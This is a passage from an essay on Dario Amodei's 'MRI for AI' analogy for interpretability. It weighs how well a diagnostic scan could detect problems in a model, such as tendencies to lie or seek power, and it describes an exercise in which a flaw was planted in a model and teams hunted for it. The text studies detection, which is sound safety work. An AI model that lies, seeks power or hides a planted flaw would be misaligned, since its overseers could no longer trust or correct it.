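The best-known comparison between interpretability and brain scanning comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By "MRI for AI" he mainly meant a diagnostic check-up. He hoped that researchers could one day examine an advanced model and be very likely to find a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would then treat the problem and scan again, as a doctor might. He expected this to be possible within five to ten years.

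AI Frontiers objects that an MRI scan can show areas associated with certain tasks but can't follow a person's thoughts neuron by neuron. That is a fair reply when Amodei describes the goal as a highly precise MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model. It is a weaker objection to the idea of a check-up, because doctors who use MRI to look for a tumour are usually examining anatomy rather than BOLD signals, and they don't need to know what each cell does.

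Checking a model for a problem requires a signal that is reliably present when the model has the problem and rarely present when it doesn't. A measure pooled over many units could support the claim that a signal carries this information. But if the problem is rare, most models that show the signal might not have the problem, as with the inference from cingulate activity to pain.

Developers can test such a scan on models whose faults they already know. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that emerges during ordinary training, so a scan that finds planted flaws still needs further testing.
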